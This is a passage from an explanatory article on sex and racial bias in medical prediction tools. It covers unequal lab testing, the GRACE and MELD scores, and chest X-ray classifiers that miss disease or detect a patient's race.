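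This argument has two weaknesses. The extra trees were trained on data from women in Michigan, so the experiment can't show what more records of women veterans would have done. The VA test data also contained very few severe cases in women, probably about 20 patients, and the 95% confidence interval around the original model's 0.711 ran from 0.652 to 0.770, so the slight worsening after retraining could easily be chance. The word "troubling" in Fierce Biotech's headline, *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*, fits the original gap better than the failed repair.

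Two studies of intensive care patients found no such gap. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* (2024) trained models on one sex and tested them on the other and found no problem after correcting for how common the injury was in each sex. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.84 in women and men, and no significant drop in any major racial group, though it had few Hispanic patients. These results make it less likely that kidney injury is inherently harder to predict in women.

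They also fit Cao's suspicion about care at the VA. Intensive care staff take blood from nearly everyone, often daily, while staff on ordinary wards have more discretion. Cao's model based its label on the highest creatinine result in each 48-hour period. If VA staff checked women's creatinine less often, some of their injuries would never appear in the data. Cao didn't measure this, but other researchers have studied the general problem.

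### How an untested patient becomes a healthy one

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients come to a hospital with a fever, and 100 in each group have a bloodstream infection. Doctors can find it only with a blood culture. They order one for 80% of the white patients and 60% of the Black patients, choosing at random within each group.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
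| Given a blood culture | 800 | 600 |
| Infections found | 80 | 60 |
| Apparent risk if untested patients count as healthy | 8% | 6% |
| Apparent risk among tested patients | 10% | 10% |

A developer who counts untested patients as healthy trains the model on infection rates of 8% for white patients and 6% for Black patients, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. As with the care-management score, leaving out race won't prevent this if other inputs differ between the groups. If the hospital then orders cultures only for patients whose predicted risk is above 7%, it will test all the white patients and none of the Black patients. Next year's records will contain no infections in Black patients. An audit before launch wouldn't have caught this, because it would have compared a predicted risk of 6% for Black patients with a recorded rate of 6%.

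Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe this feedback loop and call the difference in testing rates disparate censorship. Developers count untested patients as healthy because reading thousands of charts by hand costs too much, and a model trained only on tested patients may not work for anyone else. The assumption is also usually right, since doctors order fewer tests for people who look well, and Perets and colleagues note that patients in poor health have more data on record. But it is wrong for ill patients whom doctors overlooked, and those are the patients it is most important for a warning system to find.

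Records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are especially prone to this error because several standard definitions require a blood culture. Under those definitions, a patient who never has the test doesn't count as having sepsis. Chang and colleagues cite as an example TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis used at several hospital sites. This doesn't prove that TREWS is biased, but comparing its warnings with recorded sepsis couldn't rule out bias.

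### Who gets tested in the emergency department

In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared laboratory testing of Black and white adults across 878,134 emergency visits to teaching hospitals in Boston and Michigan. In Boston, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count, a routine test for infection and anaemia. But the white patients were nine years older on average, and nurses had judged their cases more urgent. The team therefore paired each Black patient with a white patient of the same age, sex, main complaint and triage level, leaving out anyone without a match.

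The gap in blood count testing shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7 in Boston, and was 2.0 in Michigan. White patients were also more likely to have a metabolic panel, which includes creatinine (by 1.5 and 1.9 points), and a blood culture (by 0.9 and 0.7 points). Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage (by 2.1 and 2.2 points). Triage levels might themselves be biased, but matching patients without them gave similar results.

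These gaps are much smaller than the one in the fever example. In Boston, 10.3% of the matched white patients and 9.5% of the matched Black patients had a blood culture, so Black patients were about 8% less likely to have one. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as the others, a model would estimate a Black patient's risk at 4.6% where it estimated an equally ill white patient's at 5%. The real effect is probably smaller, because doctors tend to skip the tests they expect to be negative. Troponin testing would distort a heart-attack model in the opposite direction, because the labels would be more complete for Black patients. Chang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Black patients had too few blood tests or white patients had too many.

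Testing may be more equal once patients are in intensive care. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) studied 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis at the same Boston hospital. Black patients had somewhat higher odds than white patients of a first-day test for lactate, a sign of how severe sepsis is (odds ratio 1.19). Women were as likely as men to have the first test but had about 6% fewer repeat tests. But everyone in the study already met the definition of sepsis, so we can learn little from it about patients whose infection nobody looked for.

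### When unequal testing makes a model less accurate

Measuring the effect of missing labels on a real model requires knowing which untested patients were ill. Chang and colleagues therefore simulated patients whose true condition they knew, and withheld tests from one group at a time. They then measured how accurately a model trained on the resulting records ranked patients by risk.

Unequal testing didn't always create an accuracy gap. If two groups had the same mix of patients and the disease looked the same in both, a model that didn't use group membership was equally accurate for both. Testing a lower-risk group too little had almost no effect, with an AUROC gap of at most 0.01 even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's cases. But when doctors tested the higher-risk group too little, the gap widened as they missed more of its cases. A gap also appeared when the disease looked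 different in the two groups and doctors decided whom to test using signs that fit only one group. Heart attacks are a likely example, because women's symptoms can differ from men's.

The reassuring results apply only to how the model ranks patients by risk. A model can rank patients correctly and still underestimate every patient's risk, for example by giving each one half the correct figure. A hospital that flags patients above a fixed threshold would then miss many who are ill.

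### Four ways to correct for missing labels

The simplest correction is to train only on tested patients. In the fever example this gives the right answer, 10% in both groups, because the doctors chose whom to test at random. But real doctors choose partly on information missing from the model's data. In a group of 1,000 people with chest pain and a normal heart tracing (ECG), say, 20 have a blocked artery. A doctor sends the 100 who look worst for further tests, which find 15 of the blockages. A model trained on ECGs from tested patients would learn that a normal ECG means a 15% risk, but the true figure is 2%. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this failure in models that predict heart attacks from ECGs, and cites earlier work showing that checking a model only on tested patients can also mislead.

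Reweighting uses the tested patients to represent the untested ones. If patients of a certain kind have a 25% chance of being tested, each one tested counts as four people. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to test and the patient's risk, and if every kind of patient has a reasonable chance of being tested. If doctors test only one in 100 patients of some kind, each result counts 100 times, and a single unusual case can distort the model.

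*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines reweighting with a second model that predicts the missing outcomes. Such "doubly robust" methods can give the right answer if either part is correct, but they still fail if doctors relied on something that isn't in the records, such as how ill a patient looked.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a method that also uses the untested patients. It trains a risk model on tested patients and uses it to estimate each untested patient's risk. A separate model estimates how likely each patient was to be tested. The method then refits the risk model repeatedly, updating the risk estimates each time. The lack of a positive result lowers an untested patient's estimated risk considerably if doctors usually test such patients, and hardly at all if they seldom do.

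In the main simulation, counting untested patients as healthy gave a typical AUROC of 0.657. The new method raised it to 0.787, and training only on tested patients raised it to 0.815. But the new method was usually fairer, leaving a smaller gap between the groups than other models of similar accuracy.

Chang and Wiens also used records of 5,301 Black and white patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true and hid some according to invented testing rules. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses, but neither is much better than guessing (0.5). The model trained on all the diagnoses had a larger racial gap than the new method, so missing labels can't have been the only cause of the gap.

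The new method assumes that race or sex affects who gets tested but not who is ill, once the model accounts for the other inputs. That may be reasonable for some infections, but it is doubtful for heart attacks, where the same symptoms can mean different risks in men and women.

Records alone can't show whether doctors relied on information that isn't in them. A hospital could find out by testing a random sample of the patients doctors would otherwise leave untested. Such testing is feasible for a blood test but hard to justify for an invasive heart examination.

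### What more diverse data can fix

Collecting more women's records addresses the shortage in the kidney-injury model's data, which included only a few dozen severe cases among women veterans. The Michigan results suggest that the records should come from the hospital that will use the model. For men and women combined, the original model's AUROC for any kidney injury ranged from 0.615 to 0.985 across VA hospitals, so a model trained on data balanced by sex can still perform poorly at a particular hospital.

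More records don't correct unequal testing. With ten times as many Black patients, the hospital in the fever example would still record an infection rate of 6%, and the model's developers would have more confidence in the wrong number. Black patients made 27% of the visits in the Boston emergency department study, yet they had fewer blood cultures than comparable white patients. Records from other hospitals would help only if doctors there tested the two groups more equally.

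## Heart-attack and liver-transplant scores that underestimated women's risk

The GRACE and MELD scores, unlike the VA's kidney-injury model, have guided patients' care for about 20 years. GRACE helps doctors decide who needs early treatment after certain heart attacks. MELD sets the order in which Americans with failing livers get a transplant. Both use creatinine, and neither originally adjusted for women making less of it than men. Researchers have since revised both to account for sex.

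### GRACE and its 3% threshold

When a clot blocks a heart artery completely, the heart tracing usually shows a pattern called ST elevation, and doctors reopen the artery at once. Some patients without ST elevation need an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) within a day, often followed by a stent, while others can wait. To help decide how soon a patient needs an angiogram, guidelines recommend that doctors use GRACE, a score that estimates the patient's chance of dying in hospital.

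GRACE's developers built the score in 2003 from the records of 11,389 patients in the Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events, according to *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*. It gives points for age, heart rate, blood pressure, creatinine, signs of heart failure, cardiac arrest on arrival, ST-segment changes on the electrocardiogram, and blood markers of heart damage. A patient with more than 140 points, or a risk above 3%, counts as high risk and should have early invasive treatment.

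Most of the patients used to develop and test GRACE were men. *Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score* (Wenzl, Kraler and colleagues, 2022) tested GRACE 2.0, the current version, on national records of 400,054 patients in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and 20,727 in Switzerland. The score ranked patients by risk less accurately among women (AUROC 0.82) than among men (0.86). It underestimated deaths in both sexes, but more in women.

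Women in the UK records were older than men (a median of 76 against 69) and more likely to die in hospital (5.8% against 3.9%). Age and other illnesses explained the difference in deaths, so being female did not itself seem to raise the risk. GRACE underestimated women's risk partly because of how it weighted its inputs. Women's estimated kidney function, which allows for sex, was worse than men's (62 against 73), but their median creatinine was lower (0.9 milligrams per decilitre against 1.1). Lower creatinine usually suggests healthier kidneys, so GRACE tended to give women fewer points for it. Other inputs, such as heart rate, also predicted death differently in the two sexes.

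### What GRACE 3.0 changed

Wenzl and colleagues then built GRACE 3.0, which has separate machine-learning models for women and men. Both use the original eight inputs and the old GRACE estimate. Separate models had worked badly for the small racial groups in Khor's study, but the training data for GRACE 3.0 included more than 100,000 women.

In the Swiss patients, the new score's AUROC was 0.91 for men and 0.87 for women. Both figures are improvements, but the gap is still 0.04.

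Nobody can count exactly how many women the old score wrongly placed below the 3% threshold, because a patient's true risk is unknown. The closest substitute is the share of patients the new score moved across that threshold.

| | Moved up to high risk | Moved down from high risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK women | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| UK men | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Swiss women | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Swiss men | 2.2% | 7.2% |

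The UK figures come from a fifth of the patients, whom the team excluded from training. If they hold for all 145,738 women in the UK records, GRACE 3.0 would have reclassified about 11,500 women as higher risk and 3,900 as lower risk over 12 years. In Switzerland, the numbers of women reclassified in each direction were nearly equal, and the main effect was to reclassify men as lower risk. Death rates among patients below the threshold did not rise in either sex.

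### Whether the old score cost women treatment

Women in the UK records were less likely than men to have an angiogram (48.5% against 61.9%). Wenzl and colleagues think the old score probably kept some women from early treatment, but their Swiss data don't fit this well. Among patients above the threshold, 75.0% of women and 78.2% of men had early invasive treatment, compared with 81.4% and 85.2% below it. Swiss doctors were treating low-risk patients early more often than high-risk ones, the opposite of what the guidelines advise. Women also got less early treatment than men in the same risk category, which can't be explained by the score putting women in the wrong category.

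A randomized trial gives another reason for doubt. Gale, Stocken and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of GRACE risk score in patients admitted to hospital*, assigned 42 English hospitals to use GRACE or continue usual care, and followed 3,050 patients. Patients in the GRACE hospitals received 77.3% of the recommended care they were eligible for, compared with 75.3% in the others. In both groups, only about one eligible patient in eight had an angiogram within 24 hours. Cardiac events were not significantly less common with GRACE, although the trial couldn't rule out a modest benefit. If using the score barely changes treatment, errors in the score probably don't affect treatment much either.

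It is also unclear whether the patients at highest risk gain most from early treatment, a question that also arose about care-management programmes. In *Extension of the GRACE score for non-ST-elevation acute coronary syndrome*, Wenzl, Kofoed and colleagues (2025) tested GRACE 3.0 in seven countries outside the UK and found an AUROC of 0.90. But they note that in combined trial data, the benefit of early treatment did not differ between the current GRACE risk groups.

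They therefore trained another model to predict benefit directly, using a Danish trial that had randomly assigned patients to an angiogram within 12 hours or after two to three days. Among the 1,036 patients in the hospitals set aside for testing, early treatment reduced the rate of death and other serious heart problems by 14.4 percentage points in those with a high predicted benefit, and made no clear difference to the rest. The high-benefit patients were more often women, but they were also younger and had lower creatinine, while GRACE gives more points for old age and high creatinine. The women who would gain most may therefore not be the ones GRACE 3.0 moves above the threshold. The result comes from one fairly small trial, and the model was only slightly better than chance at ranking patients by benefit.

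Guidelines still used GRACE 2.0 and the 3% threshold when that study appeared, but doctors can already use the new version through a free online calculator. *GRACE 3.0 Score*, a Zurich Heart House page linked to the developers, promotes it as directing more women to "lifesaving early invasive treatment". The new score predicts deaths better, but no trial reviewed here has tested whether using it saves women's lives.

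### Two patients with equally bad kidneys

The United States has used MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, to rank patients waiting for liver transplants since 2002. MELD uses bilirubin (a waste product the liver clears), blood clotting and creatinine to estimate a patient's risk of dying within three months. A 2016 version, MELD-Na, added sodium. Scores run from 6 to 40, and patients with higher scores get priority.

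Creatinine matters because liver failure often damages the kidneys. In the original formula it contributes

9.57 × ln(creatinine),

with levels below 1.0 counted as 1.0 and levels above 4.0 counted as 4.0.

Suppose a man and a woman, both 55, have equally diseased livers and kidneys that filter at about 39 mL/min/1.73 m². By the 2021 kidney equation, his creatinine would be 2.0 mg/dL and hers about 1.57, because she has less muscle. The liver-transplant score MELD-Na gives him 6.6 points for creatinine and her 4.3. If their sodium is normal and their other results are identical, he scores 2.3 points higher, although she is just as ill. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar estimate, that MELD-Na understated women's risk by up to 2.4 points.

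Tejedor, Bellón and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, cite large studies in which women on the waiting list had 30% higher odds of death than men and a 10% higher risk of being removed for becoming too sick. Women's transplant rate was 9% lower than men's before MELD and 14% lower afterwards, so the score seems to have widened an existing gap. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* goes further and attributes the disparity entirely to MELD.

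The gap in deaths doesn't appear in every country. In Germany, which also adopted MELD, about 24% of both women and men died or became unfit for a transplant within two years of joining the list, according to *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*. Women there had a slightly lower death rate while waiting, but their lower chance of getting a transplant offset this.

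### The 1.33 points

MELD 3.0 replaced MELD-Na in the United States on 13 July 2023. It adds 1.33 points for every woman, includes albumin (a protein made by the liver), changes the weights of the other inputs and caps creatinine at 3.0. The creatinine term becomes

(11.14 − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin)) × ln(creatinine).

The table below gives the combined points for creatinine and sex in patients with an albumin of 2.5. The man and woman in each row have the same kidney function.

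| Man's and woman's creatinine | Old formula: man, woman | MELD 3.0: man, woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.79 | 0, 0 | 0, 1.3 |
| 2.0 and 1.57 | 6.6, 4.3 | 6.5, 5.5 |
| 4.0 and 3.14 | 13.3, 11.0 | 10.2, 11.6 |

The flat bonus is an average for women on the list, so it can be right overall but wrong for most individuals, and it fits none of these three women exactly. The first has healthy kidneys and lost no points under the old formula, but she gains 1.3 points. The second gets back a little more than half of the points she loses because of her low creatinine. The third moves ahead of the man because the cap now gives both of them the same creatinine points.

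Women's total scores didn't generally rise by 1.33 points, because the other weights changed too. Akabane and colleagues (2025), in an abstract listed by Stanford Health Care, compared the two formulas in newly listed patients. The median score was 0.26 points lower under MELD 3.0 for women and 0.86 points lower for men, so the typical woman gained only about 0.6 points relative to the typical man.

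MELD 3.0 was slightly more accurate overall than the old formula. Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022) gives its C-statistic, a measure similar to the AUROC, as 0.869, compared with 0.862 for the old formula. A simulation before adoption predicted 7,788 waiting-list deaths with MELD 3.0 and 7,850 with the old formula.

### Results since July 2023

According to a presentation published by SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, women's transplant rate rose from 92 transplants per 100 person-years in the six months before the change to 106 in the six months after it. Men's rate stayed at 102.

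The share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant also fell, from 14.4% to 9.1%, while men's fell from 9.9% to 7.7%, according to the magazine Hep. Men's figures probably improved because new technology had made more donor livers usable. If women's would have improved by the same 2.2 percentage points without the new score, the score accounts for about 3 points of their 5.3-point drop.

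Women's share of transplants rose from 37.7% to 41.6% in Akabane's data, but this is less encouraging than it looks because their share of the waiting list rose almost as much, from 38.8% to 42.6%.

The improvement may not have lasted. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, followed 60,159 candidates from February 2020 to September 2024. Before MELD 3.0, women's odds of a transplant were 14% lower than men's. Their odds relative to men's rose by 36% when it began, or by 18% when the analysis allowed for a three-month adjustment period. The smaller gain was roughly enough for parity (0.86 × 1.18 = 1.01). The gain then shrank, and by the end of the study women's estimated odds relative to men's were lower than before MELD 3.0. One possible reason is that many waiting women gained points on the same day, and those near the top of the list soon had their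 transplants. The final estimate depends on a fitted trend, so it is less certain than the early gain.

Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap between women and men on the waiting list, though their figures show that the gap narrowed. Before MELD 3.0, 92.9% of women and 93.9% of men survived 180 days. Afterwards, 92.3% of women and 92.8% of men did. Their main estimate, that women's risk of death was 16% higher, averages the periods before and after the change, so it can't show the effect of MELD 3.0. They also stopped following patients who were removed from the list, so they didn't count the later deaths of women removed because they were too sick for surgery. The figures in Hep include such removals, which may partly explain why they show a larger improvement.

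### Height and the size of the donor's liver

A small woman can reach the top of the list and still wait, because a large man's liver may not fit in her abdomen. Even after the change, women without special priority had a median score of 29 at transplant, compared with 26 for men, according to Hep, so women were still sicker when they got a liver. Men also more often receive extra points for liver cancer, which is more common in men.

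Researchers disagree about how much of the original gap was due to size. The transplant surgeon Julie Heimbach told Healio that creatinine was the main cause, with height and cancer points contributing. In the data she presented, women were 8.4% less likely than men to get a transplant after adjusting for size, and 4.7% less likely after adjusting for creatinine. Tanaka and colleagues, however, found that adjusting for height removed the sex difference. These results are easier to reconcile if height partly stands in for muscle. Short people of either sex tend to have less muscle, and therefore less creatinine, and fewer donor livers fit them.

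The developers of MELD 3.0 considered height but chose sex because its effect was larger and more consistent. Di Napoli and colleagues cite an estimate that giving the shortest 8% of women one or two extra points would reduce their waiting-list deaths. The transplant system's follow-up, *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025), tracks transplant rates by height and body surface area as well as sex, so it could help show whether such a change is needed.

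### Sex gaps in small public datasets

Researchers have found similar gaps in newer machine-learning models, though on much weaker data. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) found that only three of the 60 papers they reviewed on heart-failure models discussed differences in performance between women and men. Straw had earlier reported that liver-disease models also missed more cases in women.

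The team rebuilt published models using two public datasets. In one, which covered 299 patients with heart failure, 105 of them women, the models predicted which patients would die. The team tried 16 combinations of training data and inputs, and in 13 of them the models missed a larger share of deaths among women than among men. The gap ranged from 3.4 to 17.8 percentage points. These four combinations show what happened when the team balanced the sexes in the training data or left sex out of the inputs.

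| Training data | Gap with sex as an input | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Balanced by sex | 17.8 points | 13.9 points |

Balancing the data made the gap larger. The team balanced the data by creating artificial patients from blended records of real ones, which added no information about women outside the original 105. Training on one sex and using an algorithm designed to equalize error rates didn't solve the problem either.

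These numbers are too uncertain to guide a hospital. Each test used about 90 patients, including roughly 32 women, of whom about 10 died. Missing one more of those deaths raises the false-negative rate for women by about 10 percentage points. The team repeated each test 100 times, but always on random splits of the same 299 people, so the small P-values are little evidence about women elsewhere. The study provides better evidence that developers rarely check for sex gaps than it does about the size of those gaps.

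Registries of diagnosed heart-attack patients may be missing some women because nobody recognized their heart attacks. Straw and colleagues cite research in which standard troponin criteria missed one in five heart attacks in women. Undertriage of women with chest pain can also delay the tests that would reveal a heart attack.

### Why sex has met less objection than race

The 2021 kidney equation dropped race but kept sex, and two years later MELD 3.0 added sex to the liver-transplant score. Race and sex were treated differently partly because muscle mass explains the link between sex and creatinine, while the cause of the racial difference in creatinine remains unclear.

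The race multiplier delayed Black patients' transplants, while the 1.33 points added for women move them up the list. This makes the sex adjustment easier to accept, but not more accurate. It gives the points to a tall, muscular woman but not to a short man who has lost most of his muscle to liver disease.

The rule is hardest to apply to transgender patients. When MELD 3.0 began, the transplant system added a separate field called "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation". In the journal letter *Reply*, Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that the entry in this field differed from birth sex for 96 of 28,479 candidates. They saw no sign that hospitals were using the field to gain an advantage.

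Among these candidates, 49% of the 45 transgender men and 69% of the 51 transgender women had a transplant during the study. Duong and colleagues suggest that transgender men may be at a disadvantage. The difference could be due to chance, though, and the transgender men had much lower scores when they joined the list (a median of 16 against 21), a gap far larger than 1.33 points. The letter doesn't establish which sex entry is right for a man who takes testosterone, which tends to build muscle and so raise creatinine.

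Another objection to GRACE 3.0 is that it could overestimate women's risk in a hospital that treats both sexes equally. Its model for women was trained on data from hospitals that gave women fewer angiograms, so some of the deaths it predicts may reflect worse treatment rather than biology. Wenzl and colleagues had data on sex but not gender, so they couldn't study such social influences.

For MELD, some researchers propose replacing creatinine with estimated kidney function. This would correct the second woman's score in the table more precisely than a flat bonus, but the usual estimate includes sex, so a transgender man's score would still depend on the sex his hospital recorded. Cystatin C depends much less on muscle than creatinine does, so using it would reduce the need for the adjustment, for short men as well as women.

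## Chest X-ray models that miss disease more often in some groups

Unlike GRACE and MELD, which use numbers that a doctor can read and check, an image classifier uses the pixels of a scan, and it is hard to tell which features it relies on. In 2021 researchers reported that classifiers trained on large collections of chest X-rays marked ill patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black, Hispanic, young or insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. A second team then showed that models can identify a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, which radiologists can barely do. The classifiers may miss disease because they recognise race, but the evidence for that link is weaker than the evidence for either finding.

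### From a scan to a place in the queue

A chest X-ray classifier is usually a neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of simple calculations. It gives the image a score for each of about 14 conditions, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, and a separate score for "no finding", which means none of them. If the "no finding" score passes a threshold, the classifier labels the image "no finding".

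A hospital short of radiologists could use these results for triage. Suppose 80 scans are waiting one evening and the radiologist on duty has time for 50. The software puts suspicious scans first and "no finding" scans last. A woman with a small lung tumour gets a false "no finding", and her scan waits until the next day or later. If the software had named the wrong disease, a doctor would have looked at her case that evening and could have corrected the mistake. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues therefore consider a false "no finding" potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis (*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, 2021).

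### Who gets more false "no finding" results

The team trained models on each of three public datasets and on all three combined, which together contain 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. The models received only the images. The researchers applied one threshold to everyone in a dataset and measured how many patients with a recorded abnormality the models labeled "no finding".

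In the Boston data, false "no finding" results were more common in women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid. Rates were often even higher in people who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic and Black women, for example, had more of these errors than white women. The highest rates were in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid, but these rates are less certain because only about 2% of the Boston images came from people that young.

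The other datasets give partial support. In the Stanford data, women's rate was only slightly higher than men's, according to the supplement to an earlier version of the study (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*). The NIH data showed the reverse pattern, with the highest rates in men and patients over 80. But the NIH test set included few people over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, so its data are a poor guide to ordinary hospitals. Neither dataset included race or insurance, so the findings on race and insurance come only from one Boston hospital, which had recorded this information only for patients admitted to intensive care at some point.

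Groups with more false "no finding" results generally had fewer false alarms, meaning healthy patients marked as ill. Random error would have raised both rates, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively calling patients in these groups healthy. The figures support that description but don't show why the models did this.

### Age and disease rates

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, argued that differences between the patients could produce the same pattern. In the Stanford data, for instance, 9% of X-rays from Black women over 40 showed nothing abnormal, compared with 21% from Black women under 40. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique alongside theirs, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

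Age can create a racial gap even if a model treats race identically. Suppose a model misses 15% of ill patients over 40 and 35% of ill patients under 40, whatever their race. If 20% of the ill white patients and 40% of the ill Black patients are under 40, the model misses

white patients: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 35% = 19%

Black patients: 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 35% = 23%.

Confounding bias can make a model miss disease more often in one group, but a difference in disease rates can't do this by itself. If ill patients in both groups looked alike on an X-ray, a fixed threshold would miss the same share of them in each group, however many healthy patients there were. For the miss rates to differ, the ill patients must differ in age, severity or type of disease, or the model must detect which group a patient belongs to and adjust its scores accordingly.

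Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested how much these differences matter. They trained similar models on the Boston and Stanford data and measured their errors. Then they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates. The table shows the results for "no finding" and for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

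| | Boston, original | Boston, resampled | Stanford, original | Stanford, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "no finding", Black patients | 25% | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| False "no finding", white patients | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Missed pleural effusion, Black patients | 21% | 20% | 29% | 28% |
| Missed pleural effusion, white patients | 16% | 15% | 23% | 22% |

Resampling removed the racial gap in false "no finding" results at Stanford and most of it in Boston. It didn't change the gap in missed effusions, so the make-up of the test data can't explain all of the racial gaps. In Boston, the models ranked patients by their risk of effusion as accurately among Black patients as among white patients, and gave Black patients fewer false alarms, so a lower threshold for Black patients could close the gap in missed effusions. At Stanford, the models ranked Black patients slightly less accurately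 than white patients (AUROC 0.85 against 0.87), which a new threshold wouldn't fix.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's patients. The Stanford-trained model gave false "no finding" results to 25% of Black patients and 19% of white patients in Boston, the same rates as the Boston-trained model. They took this as a sign that the gap came from the test patients and not from something the model had learned at one hospital. But two American teaching hospitals could share the same biases, so the test doesn't rule out a problem in both sets of training data. The analysis left out Hispanic patients and insurance status, so the gaps for Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid remain untested in this way.

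The explanation also doesn't remove the harm. A hospital would use the model on its actual patients, and in the original Boston data it would send 25% of ill Black patients to the back of the queue, compared with 19% of ill white patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that such a gap disadvantages a group even if a lower disease rate causes it. Bernhardt and colleagues replied in effect that the remedy depends on the cause. If the model does badly on young patients of every race, the developers should improve it for young patients, and Black patients will benefit most. Resampling the training data or adjusting the thresholds may be enough, but neither will work if the labels are wrong.

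Using a separate threshold for each group would require the software to know each patient's group, and the number of thresholds multiplies if they account for race, sex, age and insurance together. Some of those combinations have too few patients to set a threshold reliably. Equalising miss rates across groups can also create a large gap between their false alarm rates.

### Labels taken from radiologists' reports

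Nobody re-examined most of these X-rays to label them. Software read the radiologists' original reports and extracted the diagnoses, so the labels contain the radiologists' mistakes as well as the software's. When researchers compared the Stanford software with radiologists' own labels, its F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. (F1 combines missed cases and false positives, and a perfect score is 1.)

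Bernhardt and colleagues warned that biased test data can make an unfair model look fair, or the reverse. Suppose radiologists miss disease in 20 of 100 ill Black patients, and their readings are used as the correct answers when testing a model. A model that repeats their mistakes would be marked right on all 20 patients, while a better model that detects the disease would be marked wrong.

This is a serious objection to the method, but it doesn't explain the direction of the result. If a model detected disease that radiologists had missed, its apparent errors would all be false alarms. In the Boston data, Black patients had fewer false alarms than white patients and more false "no finding" results. If radiologists did miss more disease in Black patients, the measured gap is probably smaller than the real one. Mistakes by the labelling software could have widened or narrowed the measured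 gap, and only relabelling the images would show which.

The original team published a reply in which they accepted several points about disease rates, biased training data and automatic labelling, according to *Diagnosis*, a news item in The Pathologist (Lee, 2022). They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must deal with before hospitals use the models. That position is easier to defend than the original claim of selective underdiagnosis, since neither side has labels that both would trust.

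### Recognising race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or white). On chest X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.99, which is close to perfect. At other hospitals it was at least 0.91. The AUROC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

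To find out what the models used to predict race, the researchers first tested whether other patient information could predict it equally well.

| Information used to predict race | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | up to 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray itself | above 0.95 |

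None came close. The models also recognised race in patients with no recorded disease, and in images from which the team had removed the brightest areas, where bone shows. They usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. They still recognised race in some images that the team had filtered until its own radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

These tests make any single obvious explanation unlikely, but they don't rule out a combination of small differences. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when the team trained a model on data with an equal distribution of diseases, so disease may contribute more than it appears to from the table. Gichoya and colleagues also cite a study of 1,296 patients' chest X-rays in which the AUROC was only 0.66. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart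 ultrasounds but predicted race poorly, and that the race predictions seemed to rely on known confounders.

### Detecting race and using it

A disease model may retain information about race without using it to diagnose anyone. Similarly, someone could guess many patients' ethnicity from the surnames on a clinic's appointment list, but a receptionist who sorts the list by time isn't using that information.

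In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the race-recognition study, researchers trained a network to detect disease, froze all but its final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race. The resulting model reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients, which suggested that the disease model had learned to recognise race without being trained to.

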